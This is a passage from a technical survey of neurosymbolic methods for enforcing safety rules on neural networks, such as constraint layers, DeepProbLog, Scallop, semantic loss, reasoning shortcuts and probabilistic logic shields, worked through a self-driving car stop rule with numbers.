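| Rules per label | Violations, ordinary network (%) | CCN+ in training | Solver afterwards | Sequential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.46 | +1.02 | +3.86 | +7.48 |
| 3 | 8.68 | +0.02 | +2.90 | +6.16 |
| 4 | 4.04 | −1.58 | +1.60 | +3.14 |

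The changes for CCN+ are about as large as their standard errors, so CCN+ may have made no difference to accuracy. The solver helped consistently. The sequential network did best and broke the rules in at most 1.12% of these cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules will hold. On numerical outputs, training with the Disjunctive Refinement Layer increased the error compared with using no layer, while the solver reduced it slightly. Compiling the layer timed out when there were more than two rules per output.

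The way the data was made favours the solver in these results. Buleshnyi and colleagues trained a second network to give varied answers and favour permitted ones, then used the same solver repair to replace its remaining forbidden outputs with the closest permitted ones. Wherever they did this, the solver had produced the "right" answer. The comparison also changes both the method of correction and when it is applied. An experiment could separate these effects by training networks with and without the same layer, then applying it to both finished networks. Until someone does that on realistic data, an engineer should try correcting a finished network, which takes less work, before redesigning its training.

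### Limits of guarantees by construction

A constraint layer works on one input and its output at a time. It can enforce any condition that depends only on that pair, and the condition then holds throughout every input region. For example, Flinkow and colleagues trained a network to recognise the visible faces of a die and wanted it to report only physically possible combinations, even when the image changes slightly. A layer that never reports opposite faces together guarantees this for all images.

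Robustness is different because it compares outputs at different inputs. To keep f(x) within 0.05 of f(x̂), the output layer would need x̂, but a new photograph does not come with a label identifying the known image it resembles. One alternative is to limit how much each layer of the network can multiply the distance between two inputs. If the limits for three successive layers are 2, 1.5 and 1, the outputs can differ by at most three times the distance between the inputs. But this restricts the whole network and may reduce its accuracy.

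A constraint layer can even make a network less robust. If the car's controller always returns 0, it is perfectly robust, but at x = 1 and y = 0.5 the clamp changes its output to about −0.25. At x = 1.1, the upper limit falls to −0.45, so the output changes twice as much as the reading. The jump can be much larger where the permitted set has a gap. In the example with five outputs, a raw value of 4.49 becomes 3 and one of 4.51 becomes 6. Anyone who also needs robustness has to test the network with the layer attached. Flinkow and colleagues note that a logical loss can complement such architectures, so training can target robustness while the layer enforces the limits.

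An output can satisfy the property and still be a bad choice. At x = 1 and y = 0.5, the clamped output is predicted to leave the car almost exactly at the edge of its band, and a controller that always relied on the clamp would keep the car there.

When the outputs describe the world, the rule may be wrong. Traffic lights in Britain and Germany show red and yellow together before turning green, and a layer that treats the colours as mutually exclusive can never report this correctly, however clear the camera image is. Likewise, a layer that gives zero probability to pedestrians in a flower bed will miss any who walk there. Limiting a car's predictions restricts only what it can recognise, unlike a limit on its steering, which restricts what it does.

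## Passing network outputs to a probabilistic reasoning engine

A reasoning engine runs a program that computes the probability of a conclusion, such as that a car should stop, from the network's outputs. The program is still used after training, and it does not restrict what the network may recognise. During training, the gradient of the conclusion's probability flows back through the program into the network, so the network can learn from examples labelled only with the right conclusion.

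### The stop rule

Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. One network looks at a camera image and gives a probability of 0.3 that there is a pedestrian, and another gives 0.6 that the light is red. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended ProbLog, a language for logic programs with uncertain facts, so that neural networks can supply the probabilities. In their notation, the program is:

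```
nn(ped_net, Image, [yes, no]) ::
    pedestrian(Image, yes) ; pedestrian(Image, no).
nn(light_net, Image, [red, other]) ::
    light(Image, red) ; light(Image, other).

stop(Image) :- pedestrian(Image, yes).
stop(Image) :- light(Image, red).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and two rules with the same conclusion work as an "or". Each `nn` statement links a network to a set of facts, exactly one of which is true, so the network's outputs must add up to 1.

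DeepProbLog treats the answers of the two networks as independent. They allow four possible worlds:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | No |

The probability of stopping is the total probability of the first three worlds, 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.72. If the training label for this image is "stop", the loss is −log 0.72 = 0.329.

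If a is the probability of a pedestrian and b is the probability of a red light, then P(stop) = a + b − ab. Its derivative is 1 − b = 0.4 with respect to a and 1 − a = 0.7 with respect to b. The pedestrian affects the decision only if the light is not red, which has a probability of 0.4. Gradient descent therefore raises both probabilities, with more weight on the red light. With the label "do not stop", the loss would be −log 0.28 = 1.273, and training would lower both. A network can learn the wrong concepts from a "stop" label because the label does not specify which of the two reasons applied.

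The figure of 0.72 also depends on assuming that red lights and pedestrians crossing are independent. If pedestrians crossed only at red lights, the probability of stopping would be 0.6, and if they never crossed at red lights, it would be 0.9. An engineer who expects the two to be related can train one network to return a probability for each of the four combinations of red light or not and pedestrian or not.

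### Compiling the rule into a circuit

Every additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of worlds, so DeepProbLog doesn't list them. It computes the probability of a conclusion in four steps:

1. Find every instance of a rule that the conclusion depends on, and run the networks to get the probabilities.
2. Rewrite these instances as one formula, here "pedestrian or red light".
3. Compile the formula into a circuit.
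4. Evaluate the circuit from the inputs upwards, adding at each "or" and multiplying at each "and".

Without the third step, the program would add 0.3 and 0.6 and get 0.9, because it would count the world with both a pedestrian and a red light twice. The compiler rewrites the formula as "pedestrian, or else no pedestrian and a red light", which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. In a compiled circuit, the alternatives of an "or" always exclude each other and the parts of an "and" never share a fact, so adding probabilities across an "or" and multiplying them across an "and" gives the correct result. This method is called weighted model counting, and the Semantic Probabilistic Layer also uses it.

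The derivatives come from the same pass through the circuit. Each value carries its slopes with respect to the two inputs, and the usual rules of calculus combine them:

| Part of the circuit | Value | Slope for pedestrian | Slope for red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| No pedestrian | 0.7 | −1 | 0 |
| Red light | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| No pedestrian and red light | 0.42 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
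| Stop | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The networks receive the slopes in the last row and adjust their weights as usual. The logic program doesn't need access to those weights.

Manhaeve and colleagues show that this is enough to train a network inside a larger algorithm. In one test, they wrote a sorting program but left a gap where it decides whether to swap two numbers, and a network learned to fill the gap from examples of sorted lists. After training on lists of four numbers, the program sorted every test list of 64 numbers correctly. An earlier system with the same kind of gap sorted 20.65% correctly. In another test, the program modelled a game with a coin and two urns of coloured balls. From 256 games labelled only as won or lost, it learned to recognise the coin's sides and the balls' colours and estimated how often each occurred.

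### Scallop and the best proofs

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) describes a language that gives up exact probabilities to run faster. It is based on Datalog, a rule language for databases. Facts are rows in tables, and the program applies its rules repeatedly until they produce no new facts. This suits recursive rules, such as "there is a path from A to C if there is a path from A to B and B is next to C".

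Scallop attaches a tag to every fact, which records something about how the program derived it. The user chooses what the tags contain and how "and", "or" and "not" combine them, a scheme known as provenance. The simplest tags are single numbers. A more accurate kind stores proofs, which are sets of basic facts that are sufficient for a conclusion. "Stop" has two proofs: the pedestrian, with a probability of 0.3, and the red light, with 0.6. Because the number of proofs can explode, Scallop keeps only the k most probable ones and applies weighted model counting to those. For the stop rule, the options give:

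| Tags | P(stop) | Slope for pedestrian | Slope for red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for "and", maximum for "or" | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Product for "and", sum (at most 1) for "or" | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Best proof only (k = 1) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Two best proofs (k = 2) | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Keeping only the best proof (k = 1) raises the loss from 0.329 to 0.511 and leaves the pedestrian network without any gradient for this image. The resulting probability of stopping, 0.6, is too low because dropping a proof removes a reason to stop. If the program also contains the rule "drive on if not stop", the probability of driving on is too high, at 0.4 instead of 0.28. The direction of the error in a safety rule therefore depends on whether the approximated part is negated.

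Scallop keeps one proof by default. Li, Huang and Naik found that keeping three (k = 3) usually balances speed and accuracy well, and they recommend tuning the choice of tags like any other machine learning setting.

The main example is a maze game on a five-by-five grid. A network identifies what is in each cell, and a short program looks for a path to the goal that avoids enemies. After 50 training games, the Scallop system reached the goal in 99.4% of test games, while an ordinary network trained by trial and error reached it in 84.9% after 50,000. The comparison favours Scallop because its program already contained the rules of the game, which the ordinary network had to learn.

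### Probability and degree of truth

A probability of 0.6 for "the light is red" means the light is either red or not, and the network assigns a 60% chance to red. A degree of truth of 0.6 means the statement is partly true. The two are calculated differently. "The light is red and not red" has a probability of 0, but product logic gives it a truth value of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

As a result, fuzzy logics can give different values to formulas that mean the same thing. The compiled form of the stop rule is logically equivalent to the original, but two of the three fuzzy logics below disagree:

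| Formula | Exact probability | Product | Łukasiewicz | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or red light | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrian, or no pedestrian and red light | 0.72 | 0.594 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Product logic matches the probability in the first row because each fact appears only once. In the second row, "pedestrian" appears twice, and product logic treats the two appearances as unrelated. Gödel logic gives consistent values here, but it gives "red or not red" a value of 0.6 instead of 1.

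Exact counting always gives equivalent formulas the same value, so an engineer can rephrase a rule without changing the training. Approximate counting doesn't guarantee this. With k = 1, Scallop computes 0.6 for the first formula but 0.42, the probability of "no pedestrian and red light", for the second.

### Semantic loss

The same counting can serve as a training penalty. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each output of a network as the probability that a label is true. The semantic loss of a formula is then:

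loss = −log(total probability of all assignments that make the formula true)

"A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge" proves that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a list of natural requirements. Two of them are that the loss is zero when the outputs are certain and satisfy the formula, and that a stricter formula never has a lower loss. DL2 violates the second.

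To use this for the stop rule, the network needs a third output for the decision to stop. Suppose it gives "stop" a probability of 0.2. The formula "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, then stop" fails only if there is a reason to stop and the network does not stop. The formula's probability is therefore 1 − 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.424, and the semantic loss is 0.858. The slopes of that probability are 0.72 for "stop", −0.32 for "pedestrian" and −0.56 for "red light". Training raises the probability of stopping, but it also makes the network less likely to report a red light. DL2 had the same weakness with "if" rules, and only labelled images of traffic lights can counteract it.

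Semantic loss therefore combines features of both families of methods. It uses the same arithmetic as DeepProbLog, but like a DL2 loss, it applies the formula only during training, so the trained network can still report a red light and drive on. Semantic loss is also less expressive than DeepProbLog. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that semantic loss works with propositional formulas about a fixed list of labels, while rules in DeepProbLog can contain variables that stand for any object.

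Xu and colleagues first tested the simple rule that every image has exactly one label. If a network gives three labels the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rule holds with probability 0.47. For 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, this rises to 0.82. Like the DL2 condition on groups of classes, the loss thus rewards a clear choice even on images without a label. The effect on accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Images | Labelled examples | Without semantic loss | With semantic loss |
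|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 78.46 | 98.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 100 | 69.45 | 86.74 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,000 | 77.13 | 81.79 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | All | 90.96 | 90.92 |

The benefit disappeared when every image had a label, because a network that fits its labels already satisfies the rule. Xu and colleagues also tried writing the rule in fuzzy logic. One wording had a truth value of 1 whatever the network returned, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither could be used for training.

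On the grid paths described earlier, networks trained with semantic loss still gave many invalid answers. Xu and colleagues found that semantic loss also lowered the share of individual labels that were correct, from 85.91% to 83.14%.

Li, Huang and Naik applied semantic loss to a language model, RoBERTa, which read short stories about families. The model extracted relationships such as "Bob is Alice's father", and a Scallop program combined them to infer a relationship that the story did not mention. The loss penalised contradictions, such as Bob being Alice's father but Alice not being his child. The complete system did 25% better than the alternatives, which included a version of GPT-3 trained on the same task. The experiment does not show how much of this improvement came from the semantic loss and how much from the program. RoBERTa still extracted only 84.69% of the relationships correctly,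 and Li, Huang and Naik identify such misreadings as the main source of errors in Scallop programs generally.

### The cost of exact counting

Weighted model counting belongs to a class of problems, called #P-complete, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. The standard test is again the addition of handwritten digits. Two digits have 100 combinations and four have 10,000. Li, Huang and Naik measured the time for one pass through the training data, in seconds:

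| Digits to add | DeepProbLog | Scallop, k = 3 | Scallop, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21,430 | 72 | 185 |
| 3 | 30,898 | 71 | 1,430 |
| 4 | Timed out | 77 | 4,329 |

Scallop with k = 3 was about 300 times as fast as DeepProbLog at adding two digits, without losing accuracy. Raising k to 10 removed much of that speed advantage on longer sums.

Reusing a compiled circuit reduces computation without approximating. Compiling a formula can take very long, but evaluating the finished circuit takes time proportional to its size, and training evaluates the same circuit thousands of times with different probabilities. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) speeds up this evaluation. Circuits have an irregular structure that graphics cards (GPUs) handle badly, and most systems evaluated them one operation at a time. KLay sorts the operations into layers, so that a GPU can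 compute a whole layer at once, and merges repeated parts. Maene and colleagues report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude. KLay does not shorten compilation, so it does not help with rules whose circuits are too large to build.

Naik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Dolphin*, let programmers write the symbolic part in Python. The ordinary processor handles the symbols, while the GPU computes the probabilities for many examples together. Total training times, in seconds, were:

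| Task | Scallop | Dolphin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 5 digits | 924 | 54 | 17 |
| Sum of 15 digits | 7,410 | 157 | 47 |
| Handwritten formulas of up to 19 symbols | 182,000 | 16,300 | 11 |
| Whether a dashed line joins two dots | 114,000 | 19,700 | 6 |
| Family relationships | 7,830 | 924 | 8 |

Part of the gain on sums comes from how the program is written. Fifteen digits have 10¹⁵ combinations, but Dolphin's program keeps a running total and adds one digit at a time, so it processes fewer than 10,000 pairs of a total and a digit. Logic Tensor Networks, which put every combination in the GPU's memory, took 93 seconds for five digits and ran out of memory at ten.

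The running total works with the simplest tags, which multiply for "and" and add for "or". This is exact for sums because each digit has only one value at a time and the images are independent, although the same tags give 0.9 for the stop rule. Keeping only a few of the best proofs was on average 72 percentage points less accurate on sums, since a typical sum has far too many proofs, but it was 42.2 points more accurate on handwritten formulas. With a time limit of ten hours, Dolphin was up to 33% more accurate than the next best system on the largest tasks, but some slower systems caught up when they had more time. Naik and colleagues found that Dolphin was slightly less accurate than Scallop on family relationships.

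*Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) runs Scallop's Datalog programs unchanged on the GPU. Over eight applications, Lobster was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop. Training was 1.2 to 16 times as fast, and the gain varied because part of the training time goes to the neural network, which already ran on a GPU. On the RNA structure task, Lobster was 40% slower than Scallop for the shortest sequence but often about a hundred times as fast for longer ones. Exact inference in ProbLog exceeded the two-hour limit on all of these sequences.

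The Lobster study kept only the single best proof in all four training tasks. Biberstein and colleagues consider this sufficient for many programs, which is true if one explanation usually dominates. It is not sufficient for the stop rule, where a faster engine would still return 0.6. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) describes another approach, A-NeSI, which trains a second neural network to predict the result of the counting. Its predictions are also approximate.

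### Why the car's controller does not fit

The controller from the earlier sections returns a number, such as a correction of −1.5, and not the probability that a fact is true. An engineer could divide the possible corrections into intervals and train a network to give each interval a probability. But at readings of 1 and 0.5, safe corrections lie between −2.75 and −0.25, so an interval from −0.5 to 0 would contain both safe and unsafe corrections. No fixed set of intervals avoids this problem, because the limits of the safe range change with the readings. A continuous distribution would avoid it, but the program would have to compute integrals instead of sums.

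The "for all" in the car's property is a greater obstacle, because it covers infinitely many pairs of readings. An engine draws a conclusion about one input, and a "for all" in Scallop covers the rows of a table. Suppose the network gives safe corrections a probability of 0.999999 at every pair. If the engine treated a million pairs as independent facts, the probability that all of them are safe would be only 0.37, and it would approach zero as more pairs were added. Yet a controller that always picks the most probable correction might be safe everywhere. The calculation fails because it treats the outputs at different readings as separate random events, when they all come from the same weights.

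In *Differentiable Functions for Combining First-order Constraints with Deep Learning* (2019), Govindarajulu and White noted that model counting does not scale to logics with quantifiers, because even a few quantified formulas can describe situations with an unlimited number of objects. They also considered DeepProbLog a solution to a different problem, since its network supplies the inputs to a logic program. Capucci and colleagues make the same distinction, explaining that a specification for Vehicle or DL2 is a statement about the whole network as a function, whereas a probabilistic reasoning engine reasons with the network's outputs and does not directly constrain that function.

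The two approaches can still work together. Because the stop program has gradients, PGD could search for a small change to the camera image that lowers P(stop) from 0.72 to below 0.5, and training could then use the altered image. The search would handle the "for all", as it does in DL2, and the engine would only compute P(stop) for each image the search tries.

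## What a reasoning engine leaves unconstrained

Capucci and colleagues are right that a reasoning engine does not directly constrain the network's function. Training on a label such as "stop" affects the function indirectly by changing the network's weights, but the program does not limit which facts the network may output for a given image.

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing in front of a car that has a green light, and the networks in the stop program give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.02 and "red light" 0.01. The program computes a probability of about 0.03 for stopping, so the car drives on. The program applied the stop rule correctly, but the probability for "pedestrian" was wrong. Even if the networks had detected this pedestrian, they might miss the next one because of rain or a different camera angle. The program ensures that the rule is applied, but it does not ensure that the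 networks' outputs are accurate, either on familiar images or on new ones.

### Right decisions from wrong facts

False reports can still lead to correct decisions. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that learn facts, called concepts, only from labels for the final decision. These networks can learn a reasoning shortcut, which is a solution that fits those labels as well as possible even though its concepts do not match the real ones.

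The stop rule allows this because P(stop) = a + b − ab stays the same when a and b are swapped. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian has exactly the same loss as a correct one, no matter how many "stop" labels are added.

The error matters when another rule treats the two concepts differently. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a network has learned to classify pedestrians as red lights, and engineers reuse it in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. When someone steps into the road, the network detects a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance keeps going.

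Marconato and colleagues also show how to count the shortcuts when the network is always certain of its answers. For each combination of true facts in the training data, one counts the combinations the network could report instead without changing the decision. In the stop rule, only "no pedestrian, no red light" allows the car to drive on, so the network has to report it correctly. It can replace each of the other three combinations with any of those three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions. One is correct and 26 are shortcuts. The same method gives the following counts for other set-ups:

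| Training set-up | Solutions with no wrong decision | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rule, all four combinations in the data | 27 | 26 |
| The same, plus decisions by an ambulance that stops only for pedestrians | 4 | 3 |
| Stop rule, but each output can depend only on its own concept | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but pedestrians appear only at red lights | 2 | 1 |

Adding the ambulance's decisions forces the network to report pedestrians correctly. The three remaining shortcuts misreport the light only when there is a pedestrian. In the last row, the network can ignore pedestrians because the red light accounts for every stop.

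The table illustrates three of the four factors that Marconato and colleagues identify: the rules, the combinations in the data and the design of the network. The fourth is the training loss, which can include a term that rewards better concepts.

In their experiments, when one network read both images of a handwritten sum together, 96.7% of the successful DeepProbLog runs had learned a shortcut, even though the data contained every pair of digits. The share fell to zero when the design made each digit's prediction depend only on that digit. For sums, this can be done by applying the same network to each image separately. Separating the inputs is harder for a car, because one camera image contains both the pedestrian and the traffic light.

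### The driving experiment

For a more realistic test, Marconato and colleagues used BDD-OIA, a dataset of frames from real driving scenes. The network predicted 21 concepts, such as whether the road was clear, and DeepProbLog inferred from them whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The scores below penalise both missed and false detections, and 100 is perfect.

| Training | Decisions | Concepts |
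|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, decision labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a penalty for neglecting some concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| A network with concept labels but no logical rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the decision score by 3. An engineer who looked only at decision scores would have chosen the network trained without labels, whose concepts were much worse. Shortcuts do not fully explain the low concept score, since it stayed near 60 even with labels. Some of the labels were also poor, especially for the concepts needed to turn left.

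The network without rules did about as well as DeepProbLog on decisions. DeepProbLog's advantage was that its program guaranteed consistent decisions, so it never output "stop" and "move forward" at the same time.

### Whether logical losses have the same problem

Logic Tensor Networks and semantic loss are also vulnerable to shortcuts, because shortcuts arise mainly from the rules and not from the arithmetic used to apply them. Marconato and colleagues trained both methods and DeepProbLog to add handwritten digits, using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Eight pairs had only even digits and eight had only odd ones, so the networks could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right. Semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, Logic Tensor Networks 98.1 and 0.3, and DeepProbLog 85.1 and 0.1.

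*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes an even weaker rule. If a network is given three images of digits and the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third, it can label every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

The car controller's property avoids this problem because it mentions only two sensor readings and a correction, all of which have a fixed meaning in metres. Most properties written for Vehicle and DL2 also compare numbers with fixed meanings. A DL2 formula could have the same shortcuts as the stop program if it used a "pedestrian" score that was never checked against labels.

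### Remedies for shortcuts

Labelling every concept in every training image removes the ambiguity, but then the methods no longer learn concepts from decisions alone, which is one of their main attractions. Remedies that need fewer labels are less reliable. In the test with 16 pairs of digits, adding some concept labels left DeepProbLog's digit score at 0.1. A penalty for neglecting some digits did no better by itself, but combining it with the labels raised the score to 88.0. Also requiring the network to reconstruct the images raised it to 96.2. With semantic loss, no combination exceeded 61.5.

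Training on several tasks can replace concept labels if the tasks use the concepts in different ways. On another set of digit pairs, DeepProbLog scored 0.0 on the digits when it learned only their sum, 37.6 when it learned only their product, and 99.8 when it learned both together. The other two methods also exceeded 98 with both tasks, but an engineer needs to find tasks that complement each other in this way.

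In a later overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) conclude that finding an effective remedy that does not require substantial labelling is still an open problem. They stress that engineers cannot detect a shortcut from accuracy on the training data, and possibly not from accuracy on the test data either. An engineer should therefore label the concepts in at least a sample of test images, which takes much less work than labelling the training set.

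Newer proposals aim to reduce the labelling. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes, representative examples of each concept. Marra and colleagues discuss networks that take their concepts from pretrained models of images and language, but warn that these networks may inherit the pretrained models' conceptual errors.

### The dispute over independent facts

If the data are not enough to distinguish two concepts, a network's predictions should at least reflect that uncertainty. Researchers disagree about whether the usual assumption that facts are independent prevents this.

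Under the stop rule, the probability of stopping is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the predicted probabilities of a pedestrian and a red light. This equals 1 only if a or b equals 1. To reduce the loss on a "stop" image to zero, the networks must therefore become certain that there is a pedestrian or certain that the light is red, even though the label implies only that at least one of them is present.

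*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. With independent facts, semantic loss reaches its minimum only when the network assigns probability 0 or 1 to enough facts to make the formula true. In the paper's example, a traffic light must not be red and green at once. A network that treats the two lights as independent can satisfy this rule by giving one of them probability 0, but it cannot assign half the probability to "only red" and half to "only green". The paper concludes that the independence assumption makes networks overconfident and harder to train.

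In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) blame the training examples instead. They repeated the traffic light test in DeepProbLog, using a handwritten 1 for a light that was on and a 0 for one that was off. When they trained only on examples that obeyed the rule, as in the 2024 analysis, the network predicted that both lights were off for every input. When they added examples with both lights on, it learned to recognise each light. They also argue that independence does not limit what DeepProbLog can express, because it extends a language that can represent any probability distribution.

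Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that this test contains no shortcut. The rule is broken only when both digits are 1, so the network can learn what a 1 looks like from the pairs labelled as breaking it, and then work out the zeros. They chose a task in which the label shows only whether two digits differ. All 20 runs learned to predict the label, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

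An independent network cannot represent uncertainty in this task. If it gave each digit a probability of one half, all four combinations would have a probability of 0.25, and its output would not show whether the digits differed. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore trained a network with a separate output for each combination and a loss that spread the probability evenly over those that matched the label. It predicted 99.7% of the labels correctly and, when the digits differed, gave about half the probability to each order. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on the digits was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 55 for the independent network.

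On the traffic light task, however, this network recognised only 76% of the digits, while the independent one recognised 99.9%. A network that predicted the digits one after the other recognised 89%, and its confidence on the other task was off by 10.2 points. Another approach, BEARS, combines several independent networks that have learned different interpretations, so their disagreement reveals the ambiguity.

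Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires are right that independence did not cause the failure in the original example, but their result depends on each network receiving only its own light as input. The stop rule has the same logical form, with "no pedestrian" and "no red light" in place of the two lights, but both of its networks receive the whole camera image. The shortcuts therefore return, and independence does prevent the networks from representing the correct uncertainty. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that a DeepProbLog program can represent dependent facts, but only if the engineer adds further uncertain facts, and they note that tests on shared benchmarks omit this step. Marra and colleagues call independence a modelling choice and list several methods that do not assume it.

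### Probabilistic logic shields

A reasoning engine contributes most directly to safety when it checks actions before they happen. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, which gives a probability for each action, by trial and error. A traditional shield blocks actions that break a safety rule, but it has to classify each action as either safe or unsafe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use a ProbLog program to compute the probability that each action is safe. The shield then adjusts the policy:

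new probability of an action = old probability × probability that the action is safe / S

Here S is the probability that an action chosen by the old policy is safe. Suppose a car's policy accelerates with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4, and the two actions are safe with probabilities 0.2 and 0.95:

- S = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.50
- accelerate: 0.12 / 0.50 = 0.24
- brake: 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76

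The new policy chooses a safe action with probability 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.76 × 0.95 = 0.77, up from 0.50. Yang and colleagues prove that the shield never makes a policy less safe according to the safety program. The new policy's safety is the average of the squared safety probabilities divided by the average of the unsquared ones, which is the old policy's safety. Because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average, the new safety is never less than the old.

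This is an improvement, but the car still accelerates about a quarter of the time. The shield rules out an action only if the action has zero probability of being safe. If every action is equally dangerous, the shield changes nothing.

The proof also takes the safety probabilities as given. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a network's output gives a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead, and the program sets the probability that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash at 0.9. The probability that accelerating is safe is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the network misread the scene and gave the obstacle a probability of 0.1, the computed probability of safety would rise to 0.91. The car in the example above would then accelerate with probability 0.59, almost as often as without a shield.

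### What the shields achieved

Yang and colleagues combined the shield with a training loss that penalised unsafe policies, and tested this method in two games in which an agent collects stars while avoiding fire, and in a car-racing simulation. The combination worked better than either part alone. Even with perfect sensors, though, the agent still committed about half as many violations as one without a shield (50.2% fewer), and 25.7% fewer than one with a traditional shield. With sensors that were more than 99% accurate, the reductions were 51.3% and 24.5%. Rewards were similar or slightly higher.

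One reason, seen in the racing simulation, is that the sensors detected grass near the car but not the car's speed or friction, so they did not show whether it could still turn in time. Even with perfect sensors, the traditional shield caused 18% more violations than no shield. The probabilistic shield reduced violations by about half.

The standard shield judges only the next action. Yang and colleagues extended the program to look further ahead in one of the games, which required more sensors and a much larger circuit. Lower violation scores are better:

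| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (seconds) | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | Not reported |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the shield to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, instead of enlarging the program. The probability that a manoeuvre is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps, averaged over the ways it might unfold. A manoeuvre of ten steps, each 99% safe, is about 90% safe. A second network learns to estimate this probability from experience, so the engineer does not have to supply a model of how the environment changes.

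In a simulated city where the agent sometimes repeated its last action instead of taking the one it had selected, this method reduced violations by 75% compared with the one-step shield. Training the second network beforehand increased the reduction to 98%, but required collecting experience first. Ascari and colleagues assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise, so the experiment does not show how well the shield works when a network misses pedestrians.

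Reducing violations also does not necessarily keep the total risk below a limit. If every step were safe with probability 0.77, as in the worked example, ten steps would all be safe only 7% of the time. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that aim to keep the total probability of disaster below a limit. It shows that a common type, which compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one, does not guarantee this.

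They also prove that no shield can always enforce such a limit without interfering with some policies that already respect it. Suppose a system enters one of two states with equal probability, each state offers a risky action that always ends in disaster, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. A policy that takes the risky action in only one state is acceptable, but one that takes it in both is not. The shield observes only the state the system enters, so it cannot distinguish the two policies. Heck and colleagues construct shields that enforce the limit by blocking some acceptable policies. Their guarantees hold only within the assumed model of the environment.

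### Proving a property of the combined system

A proof about the network can sometimes be extended through the program. Suppose a verifier shows that, for every image in a small box around a photograph, the probability of a pedestrian stays between 0.2 and 0.4 and that of a red light between 0.5 and 0.7. P(stop) never falls when either probability rises, so two calculations give its limits:

- lower limit: 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60
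- upper limit: 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82

If the car stops whenever the result exceeds 0.5, it stops for every image in the box. Passing the ranges through the compiled circuit step by step would give looser limits of 0.5 and 0.96, because "pedestrian" appears twice in the circuit. For programs too large to evaluate exactly, Marra and colleagues describe methods that compute guaranteed upper and lower limits and tighten them as time allows.

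Such a proof shows that the decision is stable, but it would also hold for a network that had swapped its concepts. Marconato and colleagues raise this problem for tools that verify properties stated in terms of concepts, such as whether a vehicle always stops for a pedestrian on the road. If "pedestrian" in the property means the network's own output, the property can be true while the car drives towards a person the network has classified as something else. More broadly, Marra and colleagues describe establishing when guarantees for the separate parts extend to the complete system as an open research challenge.

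## Checking the trained network by attack and by proof

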